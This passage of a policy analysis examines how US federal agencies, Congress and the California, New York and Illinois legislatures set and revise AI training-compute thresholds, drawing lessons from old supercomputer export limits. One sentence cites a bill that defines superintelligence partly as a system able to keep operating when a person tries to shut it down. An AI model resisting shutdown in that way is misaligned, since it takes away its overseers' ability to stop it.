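The new measure was simpler and better at identifying specialised supercomputers, but it did not bring clusters under control. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 0.75 partly because China already had clusters on the list of the world's fastest computers. In effect, the government stopped trying to limit access to computing power in general and kept controls only on specialised machines that other countries could not easily build.

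This was also a large relaxation, since 28 of the 29 computers that the government had licensed for export to Tier 3 countries since 2002 would no longer have needed a licence. GAO could not find out why officials had chosen 0.75 over other limits, because they had not recorded their reasoning.

The Commerce Department said in 2002 that it needed a new statute to replace MTOPS. Congress had not amended the requirement since 2000, but the President adopted a new measure anyway by treating it as a change of level and sending the usual report.

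The new limit still needed updating. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise it, but the President did not report the change to Congress until February 2011. The Bureau raised the limit again after the changes described in its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. The President reported those changes to Congress in June 2016.

### One machine and one training run

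Congress shortened the waiting period in the same year that GAO reported that clusters had exceeded the limit. The shorter wait let two presidents raise the limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in little more than a year, but it did not make MTOPS a better measure of what a foreign buyer could do.

AI compute thresholds could fail in a similar way. MTOPS counted the operations of one machine, even though buyers could combine many. A compute threshold counts the operations used to train one model, but much of that model's ability may come from another model through distillation. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would cover more distilled models, along with many harmless ones, but it would still leave out the compute used to train the models they were distilled from. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that legal definitions that rely on several layers of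 proxies can easily stop serving their purpose.

A legislature can reduce this danger by letting the regulator replace the metric as well as change the threshold. Neither the American law nor the EU's AI Act clearly allows both.

Every revision from 1995 to 2006 raised the limit, so the American waiting period kept a stricter rule in force for longer, which mainly hurt exporters. If a regulator had to lower an AI compute threshold after a sudden algorithmic advance, the same wait would leave the weaker rule in force.

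## How United States federal agencies can change a threshold

President Biden set the first American compute threshold for AI without asking Congress. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department how they were training, securing and testing any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. The threshold applied from the day he signed, and the department had 90 days to start requiring reports.

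Biden meant 10^26 to be provisional. He instructed the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that determined which models companies had to report. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out, this gave the department broad discretion over the conditions themselves as well as the number. It could have added a capability test or replaced compute with another measure.

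The department published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024, 317 days after the order. The proposal kept the threshold at 10^26 and called for quarterly reports. The public had until 11 October to comment. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

A threshold set by executive order can therefore begin and end on any day a president chooses. This one lasted 448 days. If the department had finished its rule, the threshold would have been harder to remove, because an agency normally has to make a new rule to repeal an old one. An executive order also can't exceed the powers Congress has granted. The Defense Production Act was a plausible basis for demanding information, but a much weaker one for making companies test their models or delay a release.

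### Notice and comment

A federal agency usually changes a binding threshold through notice and comment, a procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes the proposed threshold and its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone can then send comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency has to answer the significant comments and explain its final choice. The new threshold normally can't take effect until at least 30 days after the agency publishes the final rule, or 60 days if the rule has large economic effects.

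Much of an agency's work on a rule goes into preparing for a lawsuit. A court can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important objection or failed to explain its decision. Judges generally accept that an agency has to choose a cutoff, but the agency would still need evidence that its compute threshold is within a reasonable range.

The White House also reviews rules that have large economic effects or raise new policy questions. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) sends the draft to other departments and checks the estimated costs and benefits. It does this before the agency publishes the proposal and again before the agency publishes the final rule. Each review can take up to 90 days and can be extended. OIRA can waive its review, and Congress can exempt a rule from it.

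The table gives rough estimates of how long it takes to change a compute threshold. Only the final wait and the usual 90-day limit on each White House review are fixed.

| Step | Hurried | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal and its reasons | 1 month | 4 months |
| White House review of the proposal | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Public comments | 1 month | 2 months |
| Answering comments and revising the rule | 1 month | 6 months |
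| White House review of the final rule | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total | 5 months | 20 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold that was right when drafting began would be about twice as high as it should be after five months and about 20 times as high after twenty. Some rules take longer than twenty months. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the time from the start of notice and comment to a final rule at several months to several years.

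The Treasury set compute thresholds after public comment in its rule on investment in Chinese AI companies. It released the proposal on 21 June 2024 and the final rule on 28 October, and the rule took effect on 2 January 2025, 195 days after the proposal. But the Treasury had already asked for comments on an outline in August 2023, so the whole process took almost 17 months. The proposal listed several possible compute thresholds and asked the public which to choose, so companies could explain what each would cost them before the Treasury decided.

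### When an agency can skip the comments

An agency can skip notice and comment for "good cause", which means the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It then usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers public comments. The agency can later revise the rule in response to those comments.

Courts interpret good cause narrowly, since an agency could otherwise call almost any problem urgent. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down an interim rule on penalties for truck engines because the rule mainly rescued one manufacturer from the consequences of its own decisions. An agency would have a much stronger case after a sudden algorithmic advance, especially if a company were about to release a dangerous model that fell below the threshold. Gradual change would be a weak justification because officials can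 foresee it, and judges have little sympathy for an agency that waits until a problem becomes urgent.

The agency also has to state its reasons in the rule. A week of testing, like Kimi K3's, might justify lowering the threshold for a few months while experts study the new method, but it would be weak support for a permanent change.

The Defense Production Act has a similar exception. Regulations under the Act need at least 30 days of public comment, but an agency can issue a temporary regulation before taking comments in "urgent and compelling" circumstances. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule, it could probably have used this exception to lower the 10^26 threshold within days.

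Rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function" need no notice and comment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export controls issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security from notice and comment, and from much of the usual court review. The Bureau can therefore put an export rule into force on the day it publishes it.

This exemption would not automatically cover a threshold for safety duties on American developers. Officials often describe AI as a matter of national security, but the agency would have to show that the rule itself concerned the military or relations with other countries. That would be hard to show for a rule requiring a San Francisco company to publish its risk assessments.

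### Chip rules and the AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau has used its freedom repeatedly to control AI chips. On 17 October 2023 it released an interim final rule that closed a gap in the controls it had introduced a year earlier. Those controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded by designing chips for China that processed data just as fast but had slower connections. The 2023 rule dropped the connection limit and added a measure of processing speed relative to the chip's size.

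The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023, 23 days after its official publication, because the Bureau waived the normal 30-day wait. Nvidia had even less time, because the government told the company on 23 October that the licence requirement already applied to its most powerful chips. Replacing the metric still took a year, and almost all of that time passed before the Bureau released the rule.

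In January 2025 the Bureau used the same procedure for a compute threshold. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion rule) limited exports of advanced chips worldwide. It also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some companies from the United States and allied countries. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the rule's effective date as 13 January, a week before Trump took office. Companies had until 15 May to submit comments and to comply with most of the rule.

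The effective threshold in the AI Diffusion rule could rise automatically. The rule did not control published model weights, or the weights of closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, less powerful closed models would no longer have been controlled, even without a new rule. This made sense for exports, because stopping a company from sending a model's weights abroad achieves little if people there can download a better model.

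The same design would be less suitable for safety rules. A published model with dangerous capabilities doesn't make the next one with those capabilities safe, and regulators might want to examine both. The adjustment also could only narrow the rule's scope, so it could not extend the rule to a model that became powerful with less than 10^26 FLOP because of an efficient new method.

Trump's officials never enforced the AI Diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)). The formal rescission came 18 months later. Until then, exporters had to work out which older rules still applied and rely on an announcement that officials could withdraw. The Bureau had to clarify in guidance on 31 May 2026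 that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

An agency can stop applying a threshold in a day by announcing that it won't enforce it. But it needs a new rule to impose a lower threshold, because companies have no duty to obey a rule that doesn't exist.

Agencies can also suspend interim rules soon after they take effect. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted firms. The rule took effect immediately and allowed a month for comments afterwards, as Tewarie (2025) explains in *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications*. About six weeks later, after the United States and China had reached a trade truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year. The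 suspension wasted much of the work companies had done in October to find out who owned their customers.

### A new limit on rented computing power

The Bureau replaced the AI Diffusion rule in November 2026. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced chips had been renting them in data centres elsewhere. Under the new interim final rule, suppliers and data centres need a licence if a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives a release date of 16 November and an expected effective date of 19 November, with comments open until January 2027.

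According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at full speed for a year, these could perform roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold. Like the old limit on supercomputer exports, the new one is based on speed, not total operations. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that officials add up the chips in linked data centres, so the Bureau seems to have learned from buyers who linked cheap computers together.

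The rule took effect immediately for new business, but data centres already over the limit had 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This is a sensible model for an urgent change to a compute threshold, because developers starting new training runs could follow the new threshold at once, while those with models already in use would have time to comply.

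The Bureau needed only three days to put the finished rule into force, so procedure cannot explain why the replacement took 18 months. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a split within the government over whether to issue the rule. The Bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

### What the courts allow

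WilmerHale also suggests that the Bureau may have exceeded its powers. The Bureau had previously advised companies that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought its existing authority was insufficient. It now holds that its 2023 rule prohibited the practice all along. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this claim with some mockery.

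Until June 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them. This makes it harder for an agency to defend itself against a claim that it has stretched a law. The limits on court review give export rules some protection from such claims, but a rule for domestic developers would have much less.

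*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small" motors, and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading. Today the court would choose whichever of the two definitions it thought fit the law better.

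The same thing could happen to a compute threshold. Suppose Congress passed a law covering models as capable as those trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, but did not authorise anyone to work out how much compute training such models would take in later years. If an agency set the threshold for 2027 at 10^25, a developer could argue that the agency had no power to set one. The agency might win, but the risk of losing might lead it to choose a more cautious number or none at all.

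Congress can avoid most of this by giving the agency explicit authority to set and update the definition, which Loper Bright still allows. But the wording has to be broad enough, because a power to adjust the amount of training compute would not let an agency switch to benchmark scores.

An agency that relies on very broad statutory wording risks a challenge under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). Halving a threshold under a law that expressly allows it would probably not count as such a decision, but creating one for the whole AI industry under an old statute that never mentions AI might. Even with explicit power to change a threshold, an agency that cut it from 10^26 to 10^23 could expect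 a challenge, because the cut would extend duties designed for a few large companies to many small ones.

The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress can delegate to agencies. A law that delegates rulemaking must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and courts have found this test easy to satisfy. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed that Congress make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. But the Court kept the existing test in June 2025, when it upheld a programme that subsidises telephone and internet service.

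An agency's power to set a threshold would probably survive even Gorsuch's version of the nondelegation doctrine if the law stated which risks the threshold should capture and what evidence the agency must consider. Choosing a number to meet a stated aim is close to what he meant by filling in details. Notice and comment is a statutory requirement, so Congress can also use the same law to shorten it, waive it or set a deadline for the final rule. The agency could then move quickly, though it would still have to explain its number in court.

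### How the federal bills would update their thresholds

None of the main bills in Congress would create such a power. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day.

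The bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a completely new definition of the systems covered, including one that uses a different metric. But the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which, like an ordinary bill, must pass both houses and be signed by the President or passed over his veto. The bill contains no fast-track procedure, so a minority of senators could block the resolution unless 60 voted to end debate. Because a rulemaking would come first, an update would take at least as long as new legislation.

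This gives Congress firm control, but the Congressional Review Act of 1996 already lets Congress overturn an ordinary new rule by passing a joint resolution within a limited period. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If Congress does nothing, the new rule stands, whereas under Hawley and Blumenthal's proposal the old threshold would stay in force, however outdated it was.

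To address this problem, the bill would require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent regulation within 360 days and update it every year, including proposals for keeping up with algorithmic efficiency. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. At a sixfold gain each year, a 10^26 threshold would be nearly 280,000 times too high by then, although extrapolating any of these rates that far would be unreliable.

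The *FRONTIER Act* would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold of 10^26, but not lower it, through notice and comment. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising it or leaving it unchanged. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after final publication. With the ordinary estimates in the table, the whole process would take about two years.

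The two-year review improves on the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission leave its threshold unchanged without explaining why. Allowing the Under Secretary only to raise the threshold is much harder to defend. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are mainly a reason to lower the threshold.

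Allowing only increases would let a developer plan a training run below 10^26 FLOP without worrying that an official might later bring it under the law, and it would prevent the agency from steadily expanding its own reach. But the bill already shields small developers from its heavier duties, which apply only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A lower compute threshold would therefore mainly add reporting duties for small developers, such as publishing information about each new model and reporting serious incidents.

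The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

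These safeguards are strong, but the emergency power would not make up for an outdated threshold, because it covers only frontier models, which the bill defines as those above 10^26 FLOP. If a company trained an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Secretary could not use the power, however dangerous the model was. The EU's designation procedure exists for this case. A small amendment would fix this by letting the Secretary designate a model below the threshold, on the same evidence and with the same right to a hearing.

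The bill would also prevent California, New York and Illinois from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, so states could not easily compensate if the federal threshold became outdated. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have limited this problem because its main provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

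Other members of Congress want to avoid compute as the main test. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as speed up AI research or keep operating when a person tries to shut it down (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). Such a definition doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve, but someone has to test each system to see whether it applies.

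### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no federal law imposed safety duties on developers based on the compute used to train a model. The Treasury's investment rule still had compute thresholds, but it applies to investors. The 10^26 threshold for exporting model weights had ended along with the AI Diffusion rule.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system in which companies can give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing. It relies on classified benchmarks administered by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Officials can revise a classified benchmark far more quickly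 than a public rule, but outsiders can't check whether it still measures the right thing, and a company that dislikes its results can decline to take part.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined AI package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would require companies to disclose when AI systems help build new models. The reported changes did not include a power to lower the compute threshold.

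All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

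## California, New York and Illinois: thresholds written into state law

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted an AI safety law with a compute threshold, while Congress is still debating its first. All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and only the state legislatures can change that number. Before choosing this design, California's legislators considered one that would have followed capability automatically and another that would have let a state agency reset the number.

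### A scope that followed capability

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models trained with less compute if they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with that much compute in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this second test as an attempt to future-proof the bill.

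As training methods improved, the second test would have covered models trained with less and less compute, without a new law or rule. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model trained with 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 matches a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If it falls threefold a year, the 2026 model needs 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

There would have been no procedural delay, but the bill left developers to evaluate each model. They would have had to compare its scores on commonly used benchmarks with those of a model that did not exist. The most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so developers would have had to guess how well a model trained with twice as much compute would have scored. Benchmarks also become less informative over time, so the 2024 tests would eventually have stopped showing which models were above the threshold.

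Only two years after the Senate vote, the test could also have covered a start-up or a well-funded university group, although the bill was aimed at the largest companies. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million.

### A number that an agency could reset

After critics argued that SB 1047 would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the capability test with a cost test. The final text covered a newly trained model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 1 January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have replaced 10^26 with another number by regulation, and 10^26 would have stayed in force until it did. The bill also set lower thresholds for fine-tuned versions of covered models, and the agency could have changed that compute threshold too.

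The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so its power was much weaker than it looks. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that training with more than 10^26 operations cost over $100 million in 2024. Heim and Koessler's lower estimate is $70 million, at which $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations. On either estimate, a training run of 10^25 operations costs far less than $100 million, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 in response to an algorithmic advance would have covered almost no additional models.

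The agency could still have raised the threshold. Falling prices would have had some of the same effect anyway, because $100 million buys more compute each year. The May text had guarded against the threshold becoming too high as algorithms improved, but the final text guarded only against it becoming too low as computing got cheaper.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis for the California State Assembly, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself." He also objected that the bill focused on the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That was a fair criticism of the final text, but legislators had removed a capability test that would have addressed much of it.

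### SB 53 and the yearly review

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It uses the 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties, but has no capability or cost test.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" from 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A later analysis by the Legislature shows that legislators had moved this role to the Department of Technology and limited it to offering guidance.

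Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department "shall make recommendations about whether and how to update" the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must do so by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The recommendations go to the Legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the official list of reports that agencies owe. The Legislature does not have to vote on them or reply.

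The stated aim of the review is that the definition should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". This is closer to monitoring the most advanced models than to covering a fixed level of danger. If the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows as projected, few of them will be at the frontier, so a department that follows the wording is more likely to recommend raising the threshold than lowering it. It could also recommend a different metric, because the section does not limit it to compute.

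### When a recommendation could become law

An ordinary California statute passed in a regular session usually takes effect on 1 January of the following year. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the Senate took its final vote on 13 September (LegiScan's *CA SB53*), and the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025)). If the department delivers its first recommendations on 1 January 2027 and legislators act on them that year, the new threshold will take effect on 1 January 2028, the same day the department's next report is due.

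An urgency statute takes effect as soon as the governor signs it and the Secretary of State files it. It needs a two-thirds vote in each house (27 senators and 54 Assembly members) and must include a statement of why the state needs it immediately to preserve public peace, health or safety. The Senate's last vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, so a two-thirds majority is realistic.

In California, a new bill normally waits 30 days before a committee can consider it, and its final text must be public for 72 hours before a vote. Legislators can skip the 30-day wait with a three-quarters vote, or by replacing the text of a bill that has already waited. They return from winter break on 4 January 2027, and could finish a bill by mid-January with full cooperation or by late February with the normal wait.

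The governor can also call a special session. Statutes passed in that session need only a simple majority and take effect on the 91st day after it ends.

| Route in California | Majority | Earliest date in force | Drift since 1 January 2027 at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency statute | Two-thirds | Mid-January to late February 2027 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Special session | Simple | April or May 2027 | 1.7 to 2 |
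| Ordinary statute | Simple | 1 January 2028 | 6 |

The dates in the first two rows are rough estimates and assume legislators want the change and agree on the number. Newsom's term ends on 4 January, so his successor would have to sign the bill. A routine yearly update would be an odd use of an urgency statute, although courts rarely question a legislature's finding of urgency.

### New York and Illinois

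New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different definition. Besides the 10^26 threshold, the original bill had a $100 million threshold for the cost of the compute, and it covered models distilled from frontier models, as the law firm Jones Walker explained at the time. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which she complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

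The amendment adopted California's definitions and, to match them, removed New York's cost test and distillation clause. Removing the cost test makes the compute threshold easier to update, because lowering the threshold would now extend the law to cheaper models. Removing the distillation clause is harder to justify, because distillation is one of the best-known ways around a compute threshold. The amended definition counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the method behind most reasoning training, but not compute used to train a teacher model.

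Illinois adopted the same definitions in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and added yearly independent audits for large developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (FLOP) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
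| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who recommends updates | Department of Technology | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| First recommendations | By 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Who can change the threshold | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |

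California's department has to consider the definitions every year. The New York and Illinois agencies only have to include "recommended updates", if they have any, in a general report on safety incidents, so they could go for years without mentioning the threshold.

The revenue test also causes a delay because it is based on the previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in February 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Until then, it has only the lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each new model and reporting serious incidents. An efficient start-up with a very capable model could therefore avoid having to publish a safety framework for most of a year, even if the compute threshold were up to date.

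New York gives its regulator the broadest power to make rules. The amended Act, as printed by the New York State Senate, lets the new office adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements. But the Act applies only to frontier models, which it defines by the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the office probably can't demand information about a model trained with 5 × 10^25.

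The office's rules could still affect borderline cases. Developers need to know whether operations spent on failed training runs, or on generating artificial training data, count toward the total, and the office could publish a method for counting them. As with the EU's guidelines, a court could reject a method that went beyond what the law's wording allows.

The Illinois agency has less power to make rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a full replacement text filed on 19 May, gave it specific tasks, such as setting the form of developers' disclosure statements and identifying equivalent federal rules, but no general power to make regulations. The definition in the enacted *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes no way to change the compute threshold.

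### How fast the legislatures moved

New York and Illinois both passed their laws quickly. New York's amendment was introduced in the Senate on 8 January 2026 (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)). The Senate passed it 58 to 1 on 28 January and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to AI Law Wiki, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, 78 days after its introduction. In Illinois, the sponsor filed the first version of the AI text on 11 May, as an amendment to an existing bill (Illinois General Assembly (2026)), and Pritzker signed the Act 56 days later.

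These times are much shorter than the eight months an ordinary EU delegated act would take, or the twenty months ordinary federal rulemaking can take. They don't include the wait before the laws took effect, 280 days in New York and 179 in Illinois, but legislators chose those waits to give companies time to prepare. A New York statute can take effect on the day the governor signs it, without a special majority. Legislators must normally have the final text for three days before they vote, but the governor can waive that requirement.

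But neither case is a good guide to a dispute about the threshold. New York's legislators were carrying out a deal they had made with the governor, and Illinois copied most of its definitions from laws that companies were already preparing to follow. By contrast, developers just below the threshold would lobby against lowering it.

Legislative calendars can also delay an update. New York's and Illinois's legislatures usually finish their main business by early June, and California's finishes by mid-September in odd-numbered years and by the end of August in even-numbered ones. If researchers published a much more efficient training method in late September, none of the three would normally be meeting. Governors can call special sessions, but they seldom do so for a technical amendment.

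### Why emergency rules cannot change the number

State agencies can make rules quickly in an emergency. In California, an agency must show that it needs to act immediately to avoid serious harm to public peace, health, safety or general welfare. If it knew about the problem early enough to use the ordinary procedure, it must also explain why it didn't. The agency normally gives five working days' notice and then sends the rule to the Office of Administrative Law, which has ten days to review it. The public can comment during the first five of those days.

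The rule can then take effect at once and lasts up to 180 days. The office may allow two renewals of up to 90 days each, for a maximum of 360 days. To keep the rule longer, the agency has to complete the ordinary process, which includes at least 45 days for public comment.

New York's procedure is faster. An agency can put an emergency rule into force on the day it files the rule with the Department of State, if it finds that public health, safety or welfare requires this and that the ordinary procedure would be against the public interest. The rule lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal lasts up to 60. The agency must propose a permanent rule by the first renewal.

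If the final version of SB 1047 had become law, the Government Operations Agency might have used an emergency rule to reset the compute threshold in less than three weeks. No agency can do this under the laws that the three states passed. An emergency speeds up rulemaking, but it doesn't give the agency more power than the legislature granted. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally can't override it. If New York's office declared an emergency and redefined frontier models as those above 10^25 FLOP, a developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 could ask a court to strike down the rule and would almost certainly win.

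Governors have wider powers when they declare a state of emergency. In 2021 a California appeals court confirmed that the governor can issue legislative orders during an emergency. But the governor can declare one only if there is a disaster or a condition of extreme peril, and a better training method alone would not qualify. A wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals might, but the threshold would already have failed by then.

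### Legislators or officials

New York's sponsors presented delegation as an advantage over California's law. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists among the Act's additional protections a dedicated office that can issue rules. Officials who work on AI all year can notice a change in training methods sooner than legislators, who handle hundreds of other subjects. They can also update a technical definition on its own, whereas a bill to change the threshold gives lobbyists a chance to seek changes to the rest of the law.

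Newsom wanted regulation to keep pace with the technology, and the expert report he had commissioned recommended the same, but he then signed a law under which setting a new threshold would ordinarily take a year. The law's yearly review helps only if legislators act on it.

Business groups have generally favoured giving state officials less discretion, including in California's most recent AI safety bills. CIO Dive reported that in September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created an AI Standards and Safety Commission and had the state develop minimum standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed both provisions and kept the audits voluntary.

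Neither law changes the compute threshold. SB 813 only adds a chapter to the Government Code (LegiScan's *CA SB813*), while SB 53's definitions are in the Business and Professions Code. AB 1405 regulates auditors and does not decide which models are frontier models. But by removing the commission, legislators gave up a permanent expert body that they could later have put in charge of the threshold.

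There are good reasons to leave the threshold to elected legislators. The threshold determines which companies have legal duties, and opponents have fewer grounds to challenge a statute in court than a regulation. Developers can also plan more easily around a number fixed in statute. Hochul's complaint about vague drafting shows that a governor who supports AI regulation may still want the legislature to define its scope precisely.

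Uniformity is another reason for fixing the threshold in statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate throughout the country. If an agency in each state could reset the number, the thresholds could soon differ.

Any one of the three states can tighten the standard for much of the country by lowering its threshold, but all three would have to raise theirs to relax it. If New York alone lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a developer with a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have to comply or keep the model out of the state, and most developers would probably comply. If New York instead raised its threshold to 10^27 FLOP, the same companies would still have to follow California's and Illinois's laws. Being able to tighten the standard through one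 state would be useful after a sudden algorithmic advance, because the response would depend on the fastest of the three legislatures.

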